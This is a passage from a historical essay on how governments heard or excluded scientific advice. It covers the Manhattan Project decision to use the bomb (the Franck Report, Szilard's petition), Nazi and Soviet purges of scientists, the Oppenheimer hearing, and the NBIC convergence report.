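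The variety of views did not produce much discussion of whether to use the bomb. According to the CERN Courier, scientists at Los Alamos were rushing to assemble the weapons, while those in Chicago had solved most of their main problems and had time to think about what would follow. The Chicago site, whose cover name was the Metallurgical Laboratory, had developed the reactors that made plutonium. Louis Morton's official history for the U.S. Army (1957) places most of the early concern about the bomb in Chicago, with small groups questioning its use by the beginning of 1945. The physicist Richard Feynman, who worked at Los Alamos, said ruefully near the end of his life that in the rush he had forgotten to think about why he had joined.

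Workload may not be the whole explanation. Chicago also had Szilard, who was persistent, and Franck, who had agreed to join only if he could later put his views on the bomb to a senior official. Oppenheimer had great authority at Los Alamos and did not encourage protest. Even so, the physicist Robert Wilson later recalled organising a meeting there on what the bomb would mean for civilisation, at which Oppenheimer argued for finishing it. The two laboratories differed in leaders, staff and deadlines at once, so nobody can say how much each difference mattered.

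Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team, is the only scientist known to have left Los Alamos on grounds of conscience. In a 1985 essay, he wrote that in March 1944 he had heard Groves say over dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviet Union. Late that year he learned that Germany had given up trying to build one, and he left at Christmas.

Several points in this account are open to dispute. Rotblat published it four decades after the event, and nobody else present is known to have recorded the remark. Groves testified in 1954 that he had regarded Russia as the enemy from about two weeks after taking charge, which makes the remark plausible but does not confirm it. Officially, Rotblat left because he was worried about his wife, who was trapped in Poland. He said this was an agreed cover story, but the worry was real and he may have had both motives. Security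 officers suspected him of planning to pass secrets to the Soviet Union, a charge he rejected as a fabrication. His departure did not start a debate, because he had agreed not to discuss his reasons with his colleagues.

### The Interim Committee

In May 1945 Stimson, with President Truman's approval, set up the Interim Committee to advise on the bomb and on atomic policy after the war. He chaired it himself. Its other members were:

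- George Harrison, an insurance company president who was working as Stimson's assistant;
- James Byrnes, Truman's personal representative and soon to be secretary of state;
- Ralph Bard, under secretary of the navy;
- William Clayton, an assistant secretary of state;
- Vannevar Bush, Karl Compton and James Conant, who had led the government's wartime science.

Generals Marshall and Groves attended some of the discussions. The history *The Manhattan Project* records that the committee also heard from executives of DuPont, Tennessee Eastman, Westinghouse and Union Carbide on 1 June. Four physicists advised the committee as a Scientific Panel: Oppenheimer, Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Karl's brother Arthur Compton, who oversaw the Chicago laboratory. The Nuclear Museum's *The Interim Committee* (2014) suggests that the panel was intended partly to appease discontented scientists.

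On 1 June the committee unanimously recommended using the bomb on Japan as soon as possible, without warning, against a military target surrounded by other buildings. Its notes, which Burr reproduces, describe the best target as a large war plant closely surrounded by workers' houses. The committee also discussed what to do about "undesirable scientists".

No member had joined the committee as an opponent of using the bomb, and none was a specialist on Japan. Congress and the public had no voice because they did not know the bomb existed. Senior admirals who believed that blockade and bombing could defeat Japan without an invasion had no seat, and the U.S. Army history found no sign that Truman asked the military staffs for their views on using the bomb. The physicists on the panel had all helped to build the bomb. The committee's lawyers, businessmen, officials and scientists came from quite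 varied disciplines and careers, but their opinions varied much less on the question that came to divide Chicago.

Secrecy also separated related decisions. On 29 May Stimson met officials who hoped to bring about an earlier surrender by telling Japan that it could keep its emperor. He was sympathetic but advised delay. Malloy (2009), in *Four Days in May*, traces this advice to the bomb. Stimson complained in his diary that he could not mention the main consideration in front of some of the people there. The meeting ended without agreement on terms. Two days later Stimson presided over the discussion of how to use the bomb. In Malloy's view, the government then settled how to use the weapon without deciding what kind of surrender it would accept.

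Malloy also finds that senior American officials discussed when, where and how to use the bomb, but he finds no evidence that any of them considered whether to use it. Other historians, including Gar Alperovitz and Martin Sherwin, think Truman made a real choice between kinds of diplomacy and warfare. But if Malloy is right, the Chicago scientists were trying to raise a question that nobody in authority had considered.

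### The Franck Report

Arthur Compton told his Chicago staff about the committee's conclusions, and Franck then formed a group to study the bomb's use, according to the Nuclear Museum's *The Franck Report* (2017). Its seven members included Szilard, the chemist Glenn Seaborg and the biophysicist Eugene Rabinowitch. Rabinowitch drafted most of the report, which the group finished on 11 June.

*The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued that the United States could not keep its atomic monopoly. Scientists elsewhere knew the basic physics, and the Soviet Union probably had uranium. Other countries might overcome the American head start in three or four years and draw level in eight to ten. (The Soviet Union tested a bomb just over four years later, although spying had sped up its work.) A larger stock of bombs would not make the country safe, because an attacker could destroy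 its crowded cities in one surprise blow. In the report's view, only an international agreement with real inspections could prevent this, and other governments would have to trust the United States enough to sign one.

The Franck Report argued that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust needed for an international agreement to control atomic weapons. It recommended showing the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. The United States might still use it on Japan afterwards, if the United Nations and the American public approved. For readers who thought agreement was hopeless, the report also made an argument based on American security alone. If an arms race was inevitable, the United States should delay even a demonstration, so that it could build up its lead before other countries knew the bomb worked.

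Some of these concerns were already familiar in Washington, where Bush and Conant had warned Stimson in September 1944 that the atomic monopoly would not last and that an arms race might follow. Sherwin points out that Franck's group and Truman's advisers both expected an atomic attack to shock the Soviet Union. Franck's group feared the shock would ruin the chance of agreement, while the advisers hoped it would make Moscow easier to deal with.

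Franck took the paper to Washington but did not get to see Stimson. On 12 June Arthur Compton sent it on with a memorandum, in which he raised doubts about its recommendations but urged Stimson to study it. Harrison summarised the main arguments for Stimson two weeks later. Nobody has established whether Stimson read the original. Army censors also inked out one sentence of the text. Where Franck and colleagues had written that the decision should not be left to "military tacticians alone", the censors substituted a phrase about considerations of tactics.

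### The Scientific Panel's reply

The committee had asked its four physicists for their opinion on the first use of the bomb, and they replied on 16 June. In *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons*, Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945) fairly reported that their fellow scientists disagreed. Some wanted a demonstration because they hoped to outlaw atomic weapons. Others wanted immediate military use because they believed it would save American lives and might help prevent future wars. The four physicists sided with the second group: "we see no acceptable alternative to direct military use."

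The panel rejected a demonstration because none seemed likely to end the war. Stimson later said that a failed demonstration would have been disastrous, and Byrnes feared that Japan, if warned, would move American prisoners into the target area. Only two bombs would be ready by August. These were serious objections to using a demonstration to make Japan surrender. But Franck's group had proposed one mainly to make a later agreement possible, and the panel addressed that aim in only one sentence.

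The physicists also said they had no special competence in political, social or military problems, and Oppenheimer said in 1954 that they "didn't know beans about the military situation". But he was already familiar with the question. Malloy notes that a committee choosing targets had met in his office on 10 and 11 May 1945 and had rejected an isolated military target, partly because the bomb might miss it.

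The panel recommended telling the Soviet Union, France and China about the weapon before using it, and many other scientists, including critics of the panel, also wanted the Soviet Union informed. On 21 June the Interim Committee advised Truman to tell Stalin at the coming Potsdam conference. Truman mentioned a powerful new weapon to Stalin there, but did not say it was atomic or offer the cooperation the panel had proposed.

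### The poll and the petition

In July 1945 Arthur Compton asked the chemist Farrington Daniels, director of the Chicago laboratory, to find out what its scientists thought. Each voter chose one of five courses. *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists* (Daniels, 1945) gives the results.

| Course of action | Votes | Per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in whatever way is militarily most effective in bringing prompt surrender at least cost to American forces | 23 | 15 |
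| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then another chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46 |
| Give an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then another chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26 |
| Withhold military use, but demonstrate the bomb publicly | 16 | 11 |
| Keep the weapon as secret as possible and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2 |

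Supporters and opponents of the bombing could both cite these figures, because about 87 per cent of the voters chose a course that allowed full use against Japan, but 85 per cent rejected going straight to the most effective military use. The most popular answer was also the vaguest, since nobody had defined a "military demonstration". A voter might have pictured an attack on a remote naval base, while an official might have thought the planned attack on a city qualified.

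Daniels's poll of the Chicago laboratory was not a random sample. Section chiefs showed the questions to some of their staff, about two-thirds of the eligible academic staff voted, and Daniels did not poll the laboratory's Argonne site. Nobody held a similar vote at Los Alamos. The poll is still the best measure of opinion at Chicago, and it suggests that the laboratory was not united against the bomb.

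Szilard had begun collecting signatures for a petition by then. The first version, *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President* (3 July 1945), asked Truman not to use atomic bombs in the current phase of the war. It gained 59 signatures in Chicago. To widen its support, he rewrote it as *A Petition to the President of the United States* (17 July 1945). The new text allowed the bomb's use if the United States had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them, but even then it asked Truman to weigh his moral responsibilities.

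Seventy people signed Szilard's petition, including Szilard himself. Some histories give a lower figure, but the archives list 70 names. The signers included Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, as well as a technician, two soldiers and a "computer", then the job title of a person who did calculations. Of the seven members of Franck's group, only Szilard and the physician J. J. Nickson signed, so even the best-known dissenters did not agree on how to protest.

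Szilard also sent copies of his petition to Oak Ridge and Los Alamos. In his cover letter of 4 July 1945, he reminded his colleagues that people blamed ordinary Germans for failing to protest against the Nazis. In *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*, Howard Gest, who signed at Oak Ridge, recalled meetings there and in Chicago about the bomb's political consequences. At Los Alamos, Teller decided against circulating the petition and later said Oppenheimer had talked him out of it.

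The petition went through army channels. Szilard gave it to Arthur Compton, who sent it with the poll to Groves's deputy on 24 July. The next day Stimson approved the order to drop the first bomb after about 3 August and others as they became available. The order included no pause in which Japan could surrender. Groves held the petition until 1 August, when a messenger took it to Stimson's office, and Truman never saw it.

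The Potsdam Declaration of 26 July set out surrender terms, which Japan's government did not accept. A defender of the bombing could argue that this met the petition's condition, but the declaration did not mention the atomic bomb or promise that the emperor could stay, and Szilard did not prompt it.

According to the documents, the poll and the petition both came about a month after the panel reported, so the panel cannot have considered either. The Army history, however, describes them before the panel's reply, and concludes that officials had considered the opponents' arguments and rejected them. Officials later listed the signers as "Important" or "Not Important" and recorded when many of them had left the project. Gene Dannen, who transcribed the documents, infers that the lists were used to punish people for signing, but the lists do not show why any individual left.

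### Did having access make a difference?

Bard's experience suggests that the scientists might have failed even with a seat on the committee. He was a member, and on 27 June he withdrew his support for an attack without warning, but the plan did not change. In *Memorandum on the Use of S-1 Bomb*, Bard (1945) proposed telling Japan two or three days before the attack. He thought that the Japanese government might be looking for an opportunity to surrender. Alperovitz cites evidence that Bard also put the case to Truman, but Bard later denied that they had met, and the White House appointment logs support his denial.

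Groves's planners wanted to bomb Kyoto, the old capital, but Stimson struck it off the target list and got Truman to agree at Potsdam. Wellerstein writes in *The Most Awful Responsibility* that Groves still regarded this as "interference" years later. Stimson warned Truman that destroying the city might turn the Japanese towards the Soviet Union after the war. The Chicago scientists had also appealed to the bomb's effect on post-war relations, but Stimson held office, saw the president in person and was asking for a different city rather than a different policy.

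What Truman knew is uncertain. His first full briefing, in April, lasted no more than 45 minutes and covered a 23-page report. In July he wrote in his journal that the target would be "a purely military one". Many historians read this as self-deception, but Wellerstein argues that Truman misunderstood the plan. If Wellerstein is right, advisers who disagreed in front of Truman might have corrected the mistake, even if none of them had opposed the bombing.

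### Variety, or a common enemy?

The project's technical history gives some support to the view that variety helped it succeed. At first most of the weapon designers at Los Alamos favoured a gun that fired one piece of nuclear material into another. The physicist Seth Neddermeyer and a small group worked on implosion, although Parsons was sceptical. In 1944 measurements showed that the gun would not work with plutonium from the reactors. The laboratory then reorganised around implosion, with help from von Neumann, Kistiakowsky and physicists in the British team. Kitcher had much the same kind of insurance in mind when he argued for keeping some people on a less promising method.

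Neddermeyer's group differed from its critics about physics and engineering, and nothing suggests that the disagreement depended on differences in politics. The clearest benefit of political tolerance was a larger hiring pool. The project gained Oppenheimer's leadership, and it also gained Fuchs, who did useful work on implosion before passing it to the Soviet Union. Groves hired able people in spite of their opinions, but he never tried to hire people so that a range of opinions would be represented.

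A shared fear of Germany better explains how people with such different politics could work together. Franck's group called it the main motive of the scientists who had started the work, and Szilard's petition opened with the same point. As long as Germany might be building a bomb, a Communist, a conservative and a refugee could each want to build one first for their own reasons, without having to agree on what should happen afterwards.

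Fear of Germany probably explains why the original coalition formed better than it explains why people kept working through the last three months of the war. Work at Los Alamos became more intense after Germany surrendered in May 1945. By then people had other reasons to continue, including the war with Japan, loyalty to colleagues and the wish to see whether the bomb would work. In Chicago the end of the German threat brought disagreements into the open, but most people there stayed at work too.

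The range of opinion on the staff is therefore poor evidence of how open the decision was. The scientists produced a good forecast of the arms race and several alternatives to a surprise attack, but others decided which papers went forward, when and in what form. Better access for the scientists might not have changed the result, since Bard had access and failed, and the Chicago scientists disagreed among themselves. But it would at least have obliged someone in authority to answer the scientists before the order went out.

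After Hiroshima the same people no longer had to send their arguments through the army. Rabinowitch helped found the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, and scientists from all the main sites lobbied Congress against a bill they believed would leave the army with too much control over atomic energy. They had allies in Congress and the White House, and in 1946 Congress gave control to a civilian commission instead.

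## What happened when governments excluded scientists on ideological grounds?

In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission withdrew Oppenheimer's security clearance. Two other governments had already gone much further. Germany began dismissing its Jewish scientists in 1933, and the Soviet leadership outlawed mainstream genetics in 1948. In both countries, people with political backing also tried to decide which scientific theories were true. The American government never told physicists which theories to accept, but excluding Oppenheimer narrowed the advice it would hear about which weapons to build.

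### The dismissals of 1933

On 7 April 1933, less than ten weeks after Hitler became chancellor, his government passed the Law for the Restoration of the Professional Civil Service. German professors were civil servants, and the law allowed the state to dismiss political opponents and anyone it classed as non-Aryan, for which one Jewish grandparent was enough. The law at first exempted veterans who had fought at the front. James Franck, one of these veterans, could have kept his chair at Göttingen but resigned in protest. The government ended the exemptions in 1935 and extended the dismissals to Austria after annexing it in 1938. According to the Joint Data Center's *German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention*, roughly 133,000 German Jewish émigrés had found refuge in the United States by 1944, including about 2,400 academics.

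Officials applying the law dismissed scientists for their ancestry or politics, regardless of the quality of their research. Some departments lost many scientists and others lost none, for reasons that had little to do with how their work was going, so economists can treat the dismissals almost as an experiment. Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, Brains, and Science*, compared their effects with those of the Allied bombing of universities. Losing 10 per cent of its scientists cut a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how widely output normally varied), and the drop persisted in the long run. Losing star scientists did much more damage. A 10 per cent loss of buildings and equipment cut output by 0.05 standard deviations, and departments recovered from it.

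Most of this harm seems to have come from losing the dismissed scientists, and less from any effect on the colleagues who stayed. Waldinger (2009), in *Peer Effects in Science*, followed the physicists, chemists and mathematicians at all German universities from 1925 to 1938. Those who stayed did not become noticeably less productive when others in their department left, although losing a co-author did set them back. Students fared worse than these colleagues. Clarivate, a company that tracks scientific citations, cites Waldinger's 2010 study of mathematicians, in which doctoral students whose departments had lost eminent professors went on to less successful careers.

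Many of the scientists whom German departments dismissed continued their work abroad, so their dismissal was not always a loss to science. In *German Jewish émigrés and US invention*, Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2014) estimated the gain to US chemistry by comparing patenting by US inventors in the émigrés' research fields with patenting in the fields of other German chemists. They found that patenting rose by 31 per cent in the émigrés' fields. Because émigrés might have moved into fields that were already growing in America, Moser and colleagues repeated the analysis using the fields in which the dismissed chemists had worked before 1933, when they had no reason to consider American prospects, and still found a substantial increase. The émigrés seem to have increased patenting mainly by attracting new researchers to their fields. According to NBER's *German-Jewish Émigrés and Innovation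 in the United States* (2014), patenting in those fields stayed high into the 1950s.

These figures do not cover the physicists who worked on the bomb. The three economists explain in a Cato Institute summary of their research that they chose chemistry because chemists patent their discoveries, while émigré physicists often did secret work and rarely patented it.

### "German physics"

While the government dismissed scientists, a small group of physicists campaigned against modern theoretical physics. Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, both Nobel laureates and early supporters of Hitler, promoted what they called Deutsche Physik, or German physics. They claimed that science depends on race, and that relativity and quantum theory were products of a Jewish taste for abstraction. Both men were experimenters who disliked the growing importance of mathematical theory, so they also had professional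 reasons to promote this doctrine.

The campaign had some success with appointments. In July 1937 an SS newspaper called Werner Heisenberg, the leading theoretical physicist still in Germany, a "white Jew" because he taught Einstein's theories. Heisenberg, who was not Jewish, appealed to Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS. Himmler cleared him after a year's investigation, but advised him to keep the theories separate from the people who had devised them. Heisenberg still did not get the Munich chair that his former teacher, Arnold Sommerfeld, had wanted for him. In 1939 it went to Wilhelm Müller, who worked on aerodynamics and opposed modern theory.

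Lenard and Stark never controlled the whole discipline. Most physicists kept using relativity and quantum mechanics, sometimes without naming Einstein. In November 1940, supporters and opponents of the "German physics" movement met in Munich, and the supporters conceded that special relativity and quantum mechanics were established parts of physics. By 1942 Heisenberg had a chair in Berlin and was running the country's leading physics institute.

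### The German bomb

The loss of ideas explains little about Germany's failure to build an atomic bomb. The German uranium project began in 1939 with Heisenberg among its leading scientists, and they could use all the modern physics they needed.

The loss of people probably mattered more, partly because some of them helped the other side. Otto Frisch had lost his post in Hamburg in 1933, and Rudolf Peierls, who was abroad when Hitler took power, did not return. In 1940, at the University of Birmingham, they worked out that a bomb would need kilograms of highly enriched uranium rather than tons. According to the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), their memorandum prompted a British study, which persuaded Churchill to go ahead and influenced Roosevelt's decision to explore the idea. The German team never did the equivalent work, and when Heisenberg heard about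 Hiroshima he was still unsure how much material a bomb needed.

But Germany did not need Frisch and Peierls to get the answer. Holloway points out that two Soviet physicists, Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton, reached a figure of 10 kilograms by building on a paper Peierls had published. German physicists could have read the same paper. Holloway mentions several reasons they might have missed the answer. Peierls thought Heisenberg, his old teacher, was bad at arithmetic. The writer Thomas Powers argued that Heisenberg knew the answer and hid it. Holloway also considers an intermediate possibility, that Heisenberg was not eager enough to work it out. When Albert Speer, the armaments minister, asked him in 1942 what resources he needed, Heisenberg named a very small sum.

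The low priority Germany gave the bomb seems to explain its failure to build one better than the dismissals do. By one estimate, the German project employed about 1,000 people. Holloway calculates that the Soviet project was no larger in early 1945, although the Soviet Union had a strong community of physicists and detailed reports from its spies. It employed over 600,000 people by 1951, after Stalin had made the bomb the state's first priority. Even if Germany had kept all its Jewish physicists, it would have needed to make the bomb a similar priority and have the resources to build it. The expulsions made a German bomb less likely and an Allied one quicker, but no evidence shows that they were decisive.

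### Lysenko's victory

The Soviet government removed geneticists from their posts and suppressed their theory. Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist, claimed that plants could pass on changes caused by their surroundings, and denied that genes control heredity. He called his doctrine Michurinist biology, after a Russian plant breeder. From the late 1930s he dominated the agricultural sciences. The police arrested Nikolai Vavilov, his most eminent opponent, in 1940, and Vavilov starved to death in prison in 1943.

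Kojevnikov (2020), in *Games of Stalinist Democracy*, disputes the many accounts that present Lysenko's final victory as the result of a campaign by Stalin's government to create a Marxist or distinctively Russian science. According to *President of Stalin's Academy* (Kojevnikov, 2019), the geneticists came close to winning. Early in 1948 party officials invited scholars to hold "creative disputes", which the geneticists used to criticise Lysenko. In April Yuri Zhdanov, the party official who supervised the sciences, also criticised him. Lysenko complained to Stalin, who took his side and personally edited the speech Lysenko was to give.

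Lysenko gave his speech in August 1948 at a session of the Academy of Agricultural Sciences, of which he was president. He kept the preparations secret, so most of his critics were absent and only a few people spoke against him. The session followed the rules of a Communist Party congress, where members could argue before a vote but not after it. Once the session declared Michurinist biology the winner, nobody could legitimately reopen the question.

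The consequences reached beyond agriculture. Later that month the leaders of the Academy of Sciences, the country's main research body, replaced the head of their biology division because his repentance had not convinced them. Institutes dismissed geneticists and closed their laboratories, and universities stopped teaching genetics as the rest of the world understood it. Lysenko kept much of his power until 1964, so the ban covered the years in which biologists elsewhere discovered the structure of DNA and began to read the genetic code. In the late 1950s some geneticists resumed work in laboratories that physicists set up for them under cover of nuclear research. The damage is harder to measure than in Germany because there are no unaffected Soviet departments for comparison.

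Lysenko's case was less typical than its fame suggests. Kojevnikov counts five large discussions that attracted Stalin's attention in these years, along with hundreds of smaller ones, and finds no consistent ideological pattern in who won. In 1950 Stalin intervened in linguistics against the followers of Nikolai Marr, whose doctrine was revolutionary and anti-Western, and in favour of conventional comparative linguistics. The better theory won, but by much the same procedure that had left biologists with a worse one. In both fields, evidence had little influence on the outcome and there was no reliable way to correct a mistake.

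### The physics conference that never met

Physics looked likely to come under the same ideological control as biology. Critics had long attacked relativity and quantum mechanics for "idealism", which in Soviet philosophy meant treating ideas as more fundamental than matter. In the late 1940s they added the charge of "cosmopolitanism", mostly against Jews. In November 1948 the minister of higher education and the physicist Sergei Vavilov, president of the Academy of Sciences and brother of the dead geneticist Nikolai Vavilov, drafted a letter asking the party to allow a national conference on idealism in physics. Officials scheduled it for 21 March 1949 and planned for 600 participants.

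Kojevnikov's account of the preparations for the conference suggests that the dispute was mainly about jobs and status. Professors at Moscow University resented the Academy's hold on journals, privileges and money. They and their allies attended the organising committee's meetings at least twice as often as their opponents and spoke at least three times as often. The committee held 41 rehearsal sessions over three months and told some of the accused to rewrite their speeches as confessions. In its draft resolution, it criticised leading academicians and asked for new editorial boards and more research money for universities. Nobody on the committee accused quantum mechanics itself of idealism. Kojevnikov thinks the conference would have changed who ran Soviet physics without banning any theory, had it met.

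The planned conference did not take place. Physicists later said that Igor Kurchatov, the scientific director of the bomb project, had warned Lavrenty Beria, Stalin's security chief, that a purge of modern physics would harm the work. In some versions, Stalin then called off the meeting. Holloway accepted the story in his history of the Soviet bomb. *The nuclear shield in the 'thirty-year war' of physicists against ignorant criticism* (1999) also links the physicists' defence of their theories to the history of Soviet nuclear weapons.

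Kojevnikov doubts the story because no document supports it and nothing shows that Beria or Stalin took part in the decision, which came from the party's Secretariat. He also argues that an official could hardly have claimed, even in private, that correct philosophy might damage correct physics, and that Kurchatov was in a weak position because he had not yet proved he could build a bomb. The minister had asked for a new date of 10 May. Dmitry Shepilov, the head of the propaganda department, supported a postponement but left out the date, and the Secretariat approved his wording on 9 April, apparently without much discussion. Nobody set another date. Kojevnikov suspects a quiet intrigue involving Sergei Vavilov, who had business with the Secretariat on 9 April.

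Neither explanation is proved. A private warning from Kurchatov might have left no trace in the archives, and Kojevnikov infers Vavilov's part in the affair largely from his probable presence. The two historians come closer to agreeing that work on the bomb protected individuals. Kojevnikov notes that the organising committee's attacks did not touch people on the project. Holloway describes Khariton, who ran the Soviet weapons laboratory although he was Jewish, had taken his doctorate in Cambridge and had a mother in Jerusalem. A secret police official once told Khariton that many people wrote letters denouncing him, but that the official didn't believe any of them. Holloway thinks Beria protected such scientists only while they were useful.

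A reviewer in The New York Review of Books argues that Soviet physics survived because brave men such as Yakov Frenkel, Abram Ioffe and Igor Tamm defended it, and because it had no ambitious charlatan like Lysenko. That may be true of the 1930s, but by 1949 some university physicists were quite willing to use ideology against their rivals. Unlike Lysenko, they never obtained Stalin's support.

### The advice against the hydrogen bomb

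The American dispute began with the first Soviet atomic test in August 1949. Some scientists and officials wanted to respond by developing a hydrogen bomb, then known as the Super. The Atomic Energy Commission asked its General Advisory Committee, which Oppenheimer chaired, whether to begin an all-out effort to build one.

The General Advisory Committee (1949) met on 29 and 30 October, without the chemist Glenn Seaborg, who was in Europe. None of the eight members present would endorse the proposal to develop the hydrogen bomb. They thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years, but that only a full test could show whether a design worked. Once the fuel ignited, its makers could add more deuterium, which was cheap, and make the explosion as large as they liked. It would likely damage hundreds of square miles, so the weapon would inevitably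 kill huge numbers of civilians. The committee did not oppose nuclear weapons in general, and in the same report it recommended studies of new plants for making bomb material and more work on atomic weapons for the battlefield.

The members disagreed about whether the United States should renounce the weapon unconditionally. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, thought it should, and wrote in the majority annex that a super bomb "should never be produced". They argued that American restraint might set an example, and that a large stock of atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate if the Soviet Union used a hydrogen bomb. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but wanted the American commitment to depend on the Soviet response. In their minority annex, they proposed inviting other nations to join a pledge not to develop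 it, and thought existing instruments would probably detect a test by any country that broke the pledge.

In 1945 Oppenheimer and Fermi said they had no special competence in politics or military affairs, but four years later their advice relied on judgements about morality, world opinion and deterrence. Supporters of the hydrogen bomb could reasonably ask why physicists should have more influence than anyone else on these questions. The commissioners acknowledged to President Truman, in a report printed in the U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949, National Security Affairs*, that the Commission could not finally settle the matter.

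Truman also heard from supporters of the weapon, including the physicists Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, influential members of Congress and Lewis Strauss, one of the commissioners. He asked the secretaries of state and defence and the Commission's chairman, David Lilienthal, to advise him. Lilienthal recalled that their final meeting with Truman lasted seven minutes. Truman asked whether the Russians could build such a bomb, and when his advisers said yes, he concluded that he had no choice. On 31 January 1950 he announced that the work would continue.

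The committee's technical forecast was sound. Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a workable design in 1951, and the United States tested it in November 1952. The majority was too hopeful in doubting that the Soviet Union would have a comparable weapon within ten years, since the Soviets tested one in 1955. Whether restraint would have worked is still disputed. Herbert York, the first director of the rival weapons laboratory founded in 1952, argued in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the committee's advice was basically right. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have treated American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness.

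### The 1954 hearing

In November 1953 William Borden, a former senior aide to the congressional committee on atomic energy, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was more likely than not a Soviet agent. President Eisenhower cut off Oppenheimer's access to secrets, and the Atomic Energy Commission, which Strauss now chaired, brought charges. Most concerned Communist associations that the army had known about when Groves ordered his clearance in 1943, but the last charge was that he had opposed the hydrogen bomb.

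Unlike the dismissed German professors, Oppenheimer had a hearing and lawyers, but the hearing was unfair. The board's lawyer, Roger Robb, used secret files that the defence could not see, and the FBI gave Strauss reports of Oppenheimer's wiretapped conversations with his lawyers.

Robb questioned Oppenheimer closely about the advice of 1949. Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* reproduces some of the testimony. Oppenheimer said the committee had made clear to the Commission that its opposition was not unqualified and permanent. When Robb reminded him of the majority annex, Oppenheimer conceded it had opposed the whole programme as well as a crash effort. Robb also challenged his claim that the committee had been nearly unanimous. Seaborg, who missed the meeting, had written to Oppenheimer beforehand that he deplored the prospect of the weapon but could not conclude that the country should refrain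 from developing it.

The board voted 2–1 against restoring Oppenheimer's clearance. The majority found him loyal and discreet, but called his conduct over the hydrogen bomb disturbing, partly because he had not supported the programme with enthusiasm after Truman's decision. On 29 June 1954 the Commission upheld the result 4–1, with the physicist Henry Smyth dissenting. It cited Oppenheimer's associations and defects of character as its reasons, but did not cite his advice on the bomb.

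In December 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death, the US energy secretary, Jennifer Granholm, vacated the Commission's decision because the process had been unfair and had broken the Commission's own rules.

### Had Oppenheimer's circle dominated the advice?

Oppenheimer's opponents believed they were breaking a monopoly. The physicist Luis Alvarez testified that whenever he met an opponent of the hydrogen bomb, he saw Oppenheimer's influence on that person's mind. David Griggs, a former chief scientist of the Air Force, described a small group around Oppenheimer that he thought was working against American strategic air power. Teller said he would feel safer if the country's vital interests were in other hands.

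The charge had some basis. Oppenheimer had chaired the General Advisory Committee since its creation, sat on several other government panels and had worked with most of the committee's members during the war. Hewlett and Duncan record in *Atomic Shield* that physical scientists so dominated the committee that the Commission saw a need for a separate one on the life sciences. Able physicists outside the committee wanted the hydrogen bomb, yet nobody at its October 1949 meeting argued for an all-out effort to build one. One opinion therefore seems to have been more common on the committee than among the people qualified to sit on it.

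That falls well short of capture. Conant seems to have opposed the weapon before Oppenheimer had made up his mind, so the chairman's influence does not fully explain the members' agreement. Supporters of the bomb had other ways to reach the president, and he rejected the committee's advice within three months. The government could also change the committee's membership without accusing anyone of disloyalty. In 1952 the terms of Oppenheimer, Conant and Lee DuBridge ended, and the new members included John von Neumann and Eugene Wigner, who took a much harder line towards the Soviet Union.

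By 1954, the government no longer needed to remove Oppenheimer to hear other opinions. He had left the committee two years earlier, and his contract as a consultant was due to expire the day after the Commission's vote, so the direct loss of advice was small. The larger risk was that other scientists would avoid giving unwelcome advice if they thought they might lose their clearances for it. Vannevar Bush told the board that it appeared to be trying a man for his opinions.

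It is difficult to know how many scientists fell silent as a result. The hearing did not remove everyone who shared Oppenheimer's views. Rabi, who had condemned the hydrogen bomb more strongly than Oppenheimer and testified in his defence, chaired the General Advisory Committee until 1956. The following year he joined Eisenhower's new science advisory committee.

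## What happened when one vision led a civilian technology programme?

Since 2000, critics have accused three civilian ventures of following a single vision: American plans for nanotechnology and related fields, the European Union's Human Brain Project, and the US President's Council on Bioethics. Nobody went to prison or lost a security clearance over them, and the critics could publish their complaints. That makes it easier to apply the four-part test for capture: whether one view was over-represented relative to its share among the qualified people available, whether that changed the results, whether objections could alter decisions, and whether anyone could reverse that view's dominance.

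### Improving human performance

In December 2001 the US National Science Foundation, which funds much of the country's basic research, held a workshop with the Department of Commerce on combining nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules) with biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science (together, NBIC). Mihail Roco, a chief architect of the government's nanotechnology programme, and William Bainbridge, a sociologist at the Foundation, edited the resulting report, *Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance* (2002).

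Many of the report's roughly 70 articles dealt with health, education and national security, but others were much more speculative. One contributor imagined an extra sense that would let people absorb a whole book at once, and others expected direct links between brains and machines to transform factories and ensure military superiority. The New Atlantis' *Carried Away with Convergence* mocked the report's promise of a golden age and the verse one contributor wrote about it.

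Critics thought the report promoted a transhumanist agenda. Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome ageing, the limits of human intelligence and, in some versions, the need for a body. *Transhumanism in Emerging Technoscience as a Challenge for the Humanities* (Coenen, 2014) calls Bainbridge a senior transhumanist with surprising influence on research policy. Bainbridge wrote in 2004 that people might one day leave their bodies to live as data, and that they should see this as a liberation. Coenen adds that participants in the first workshop seriously discussed copying human minds into computers. Nanowerk (2008) reported that influential people within the initiative had sought an open alliance with the transhumanist movement.

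This is good evidence that transhumanists had unusual influence over one report. To show that they had captured a research programme, critics would also need to find the report's aims in what laboratories did. In *Converging Technologies and their impact on the Social Sciences and Humanities*, a study for the European Commission, Andler, Barthelmé and colleagues (2008) looked for those aims. They sorted more than 100 research and application areas into eight fields and compared the visions for each field with its latest research. The visions and the research were far apart in all eight fields, and furthest apart in brain enhancement, physical enhancement and synthetic biology. Neuroscientists and biomedical researchers were working mainly on treatments for illness. Some scientists in the relevant fields had never heard of "converging technologies".

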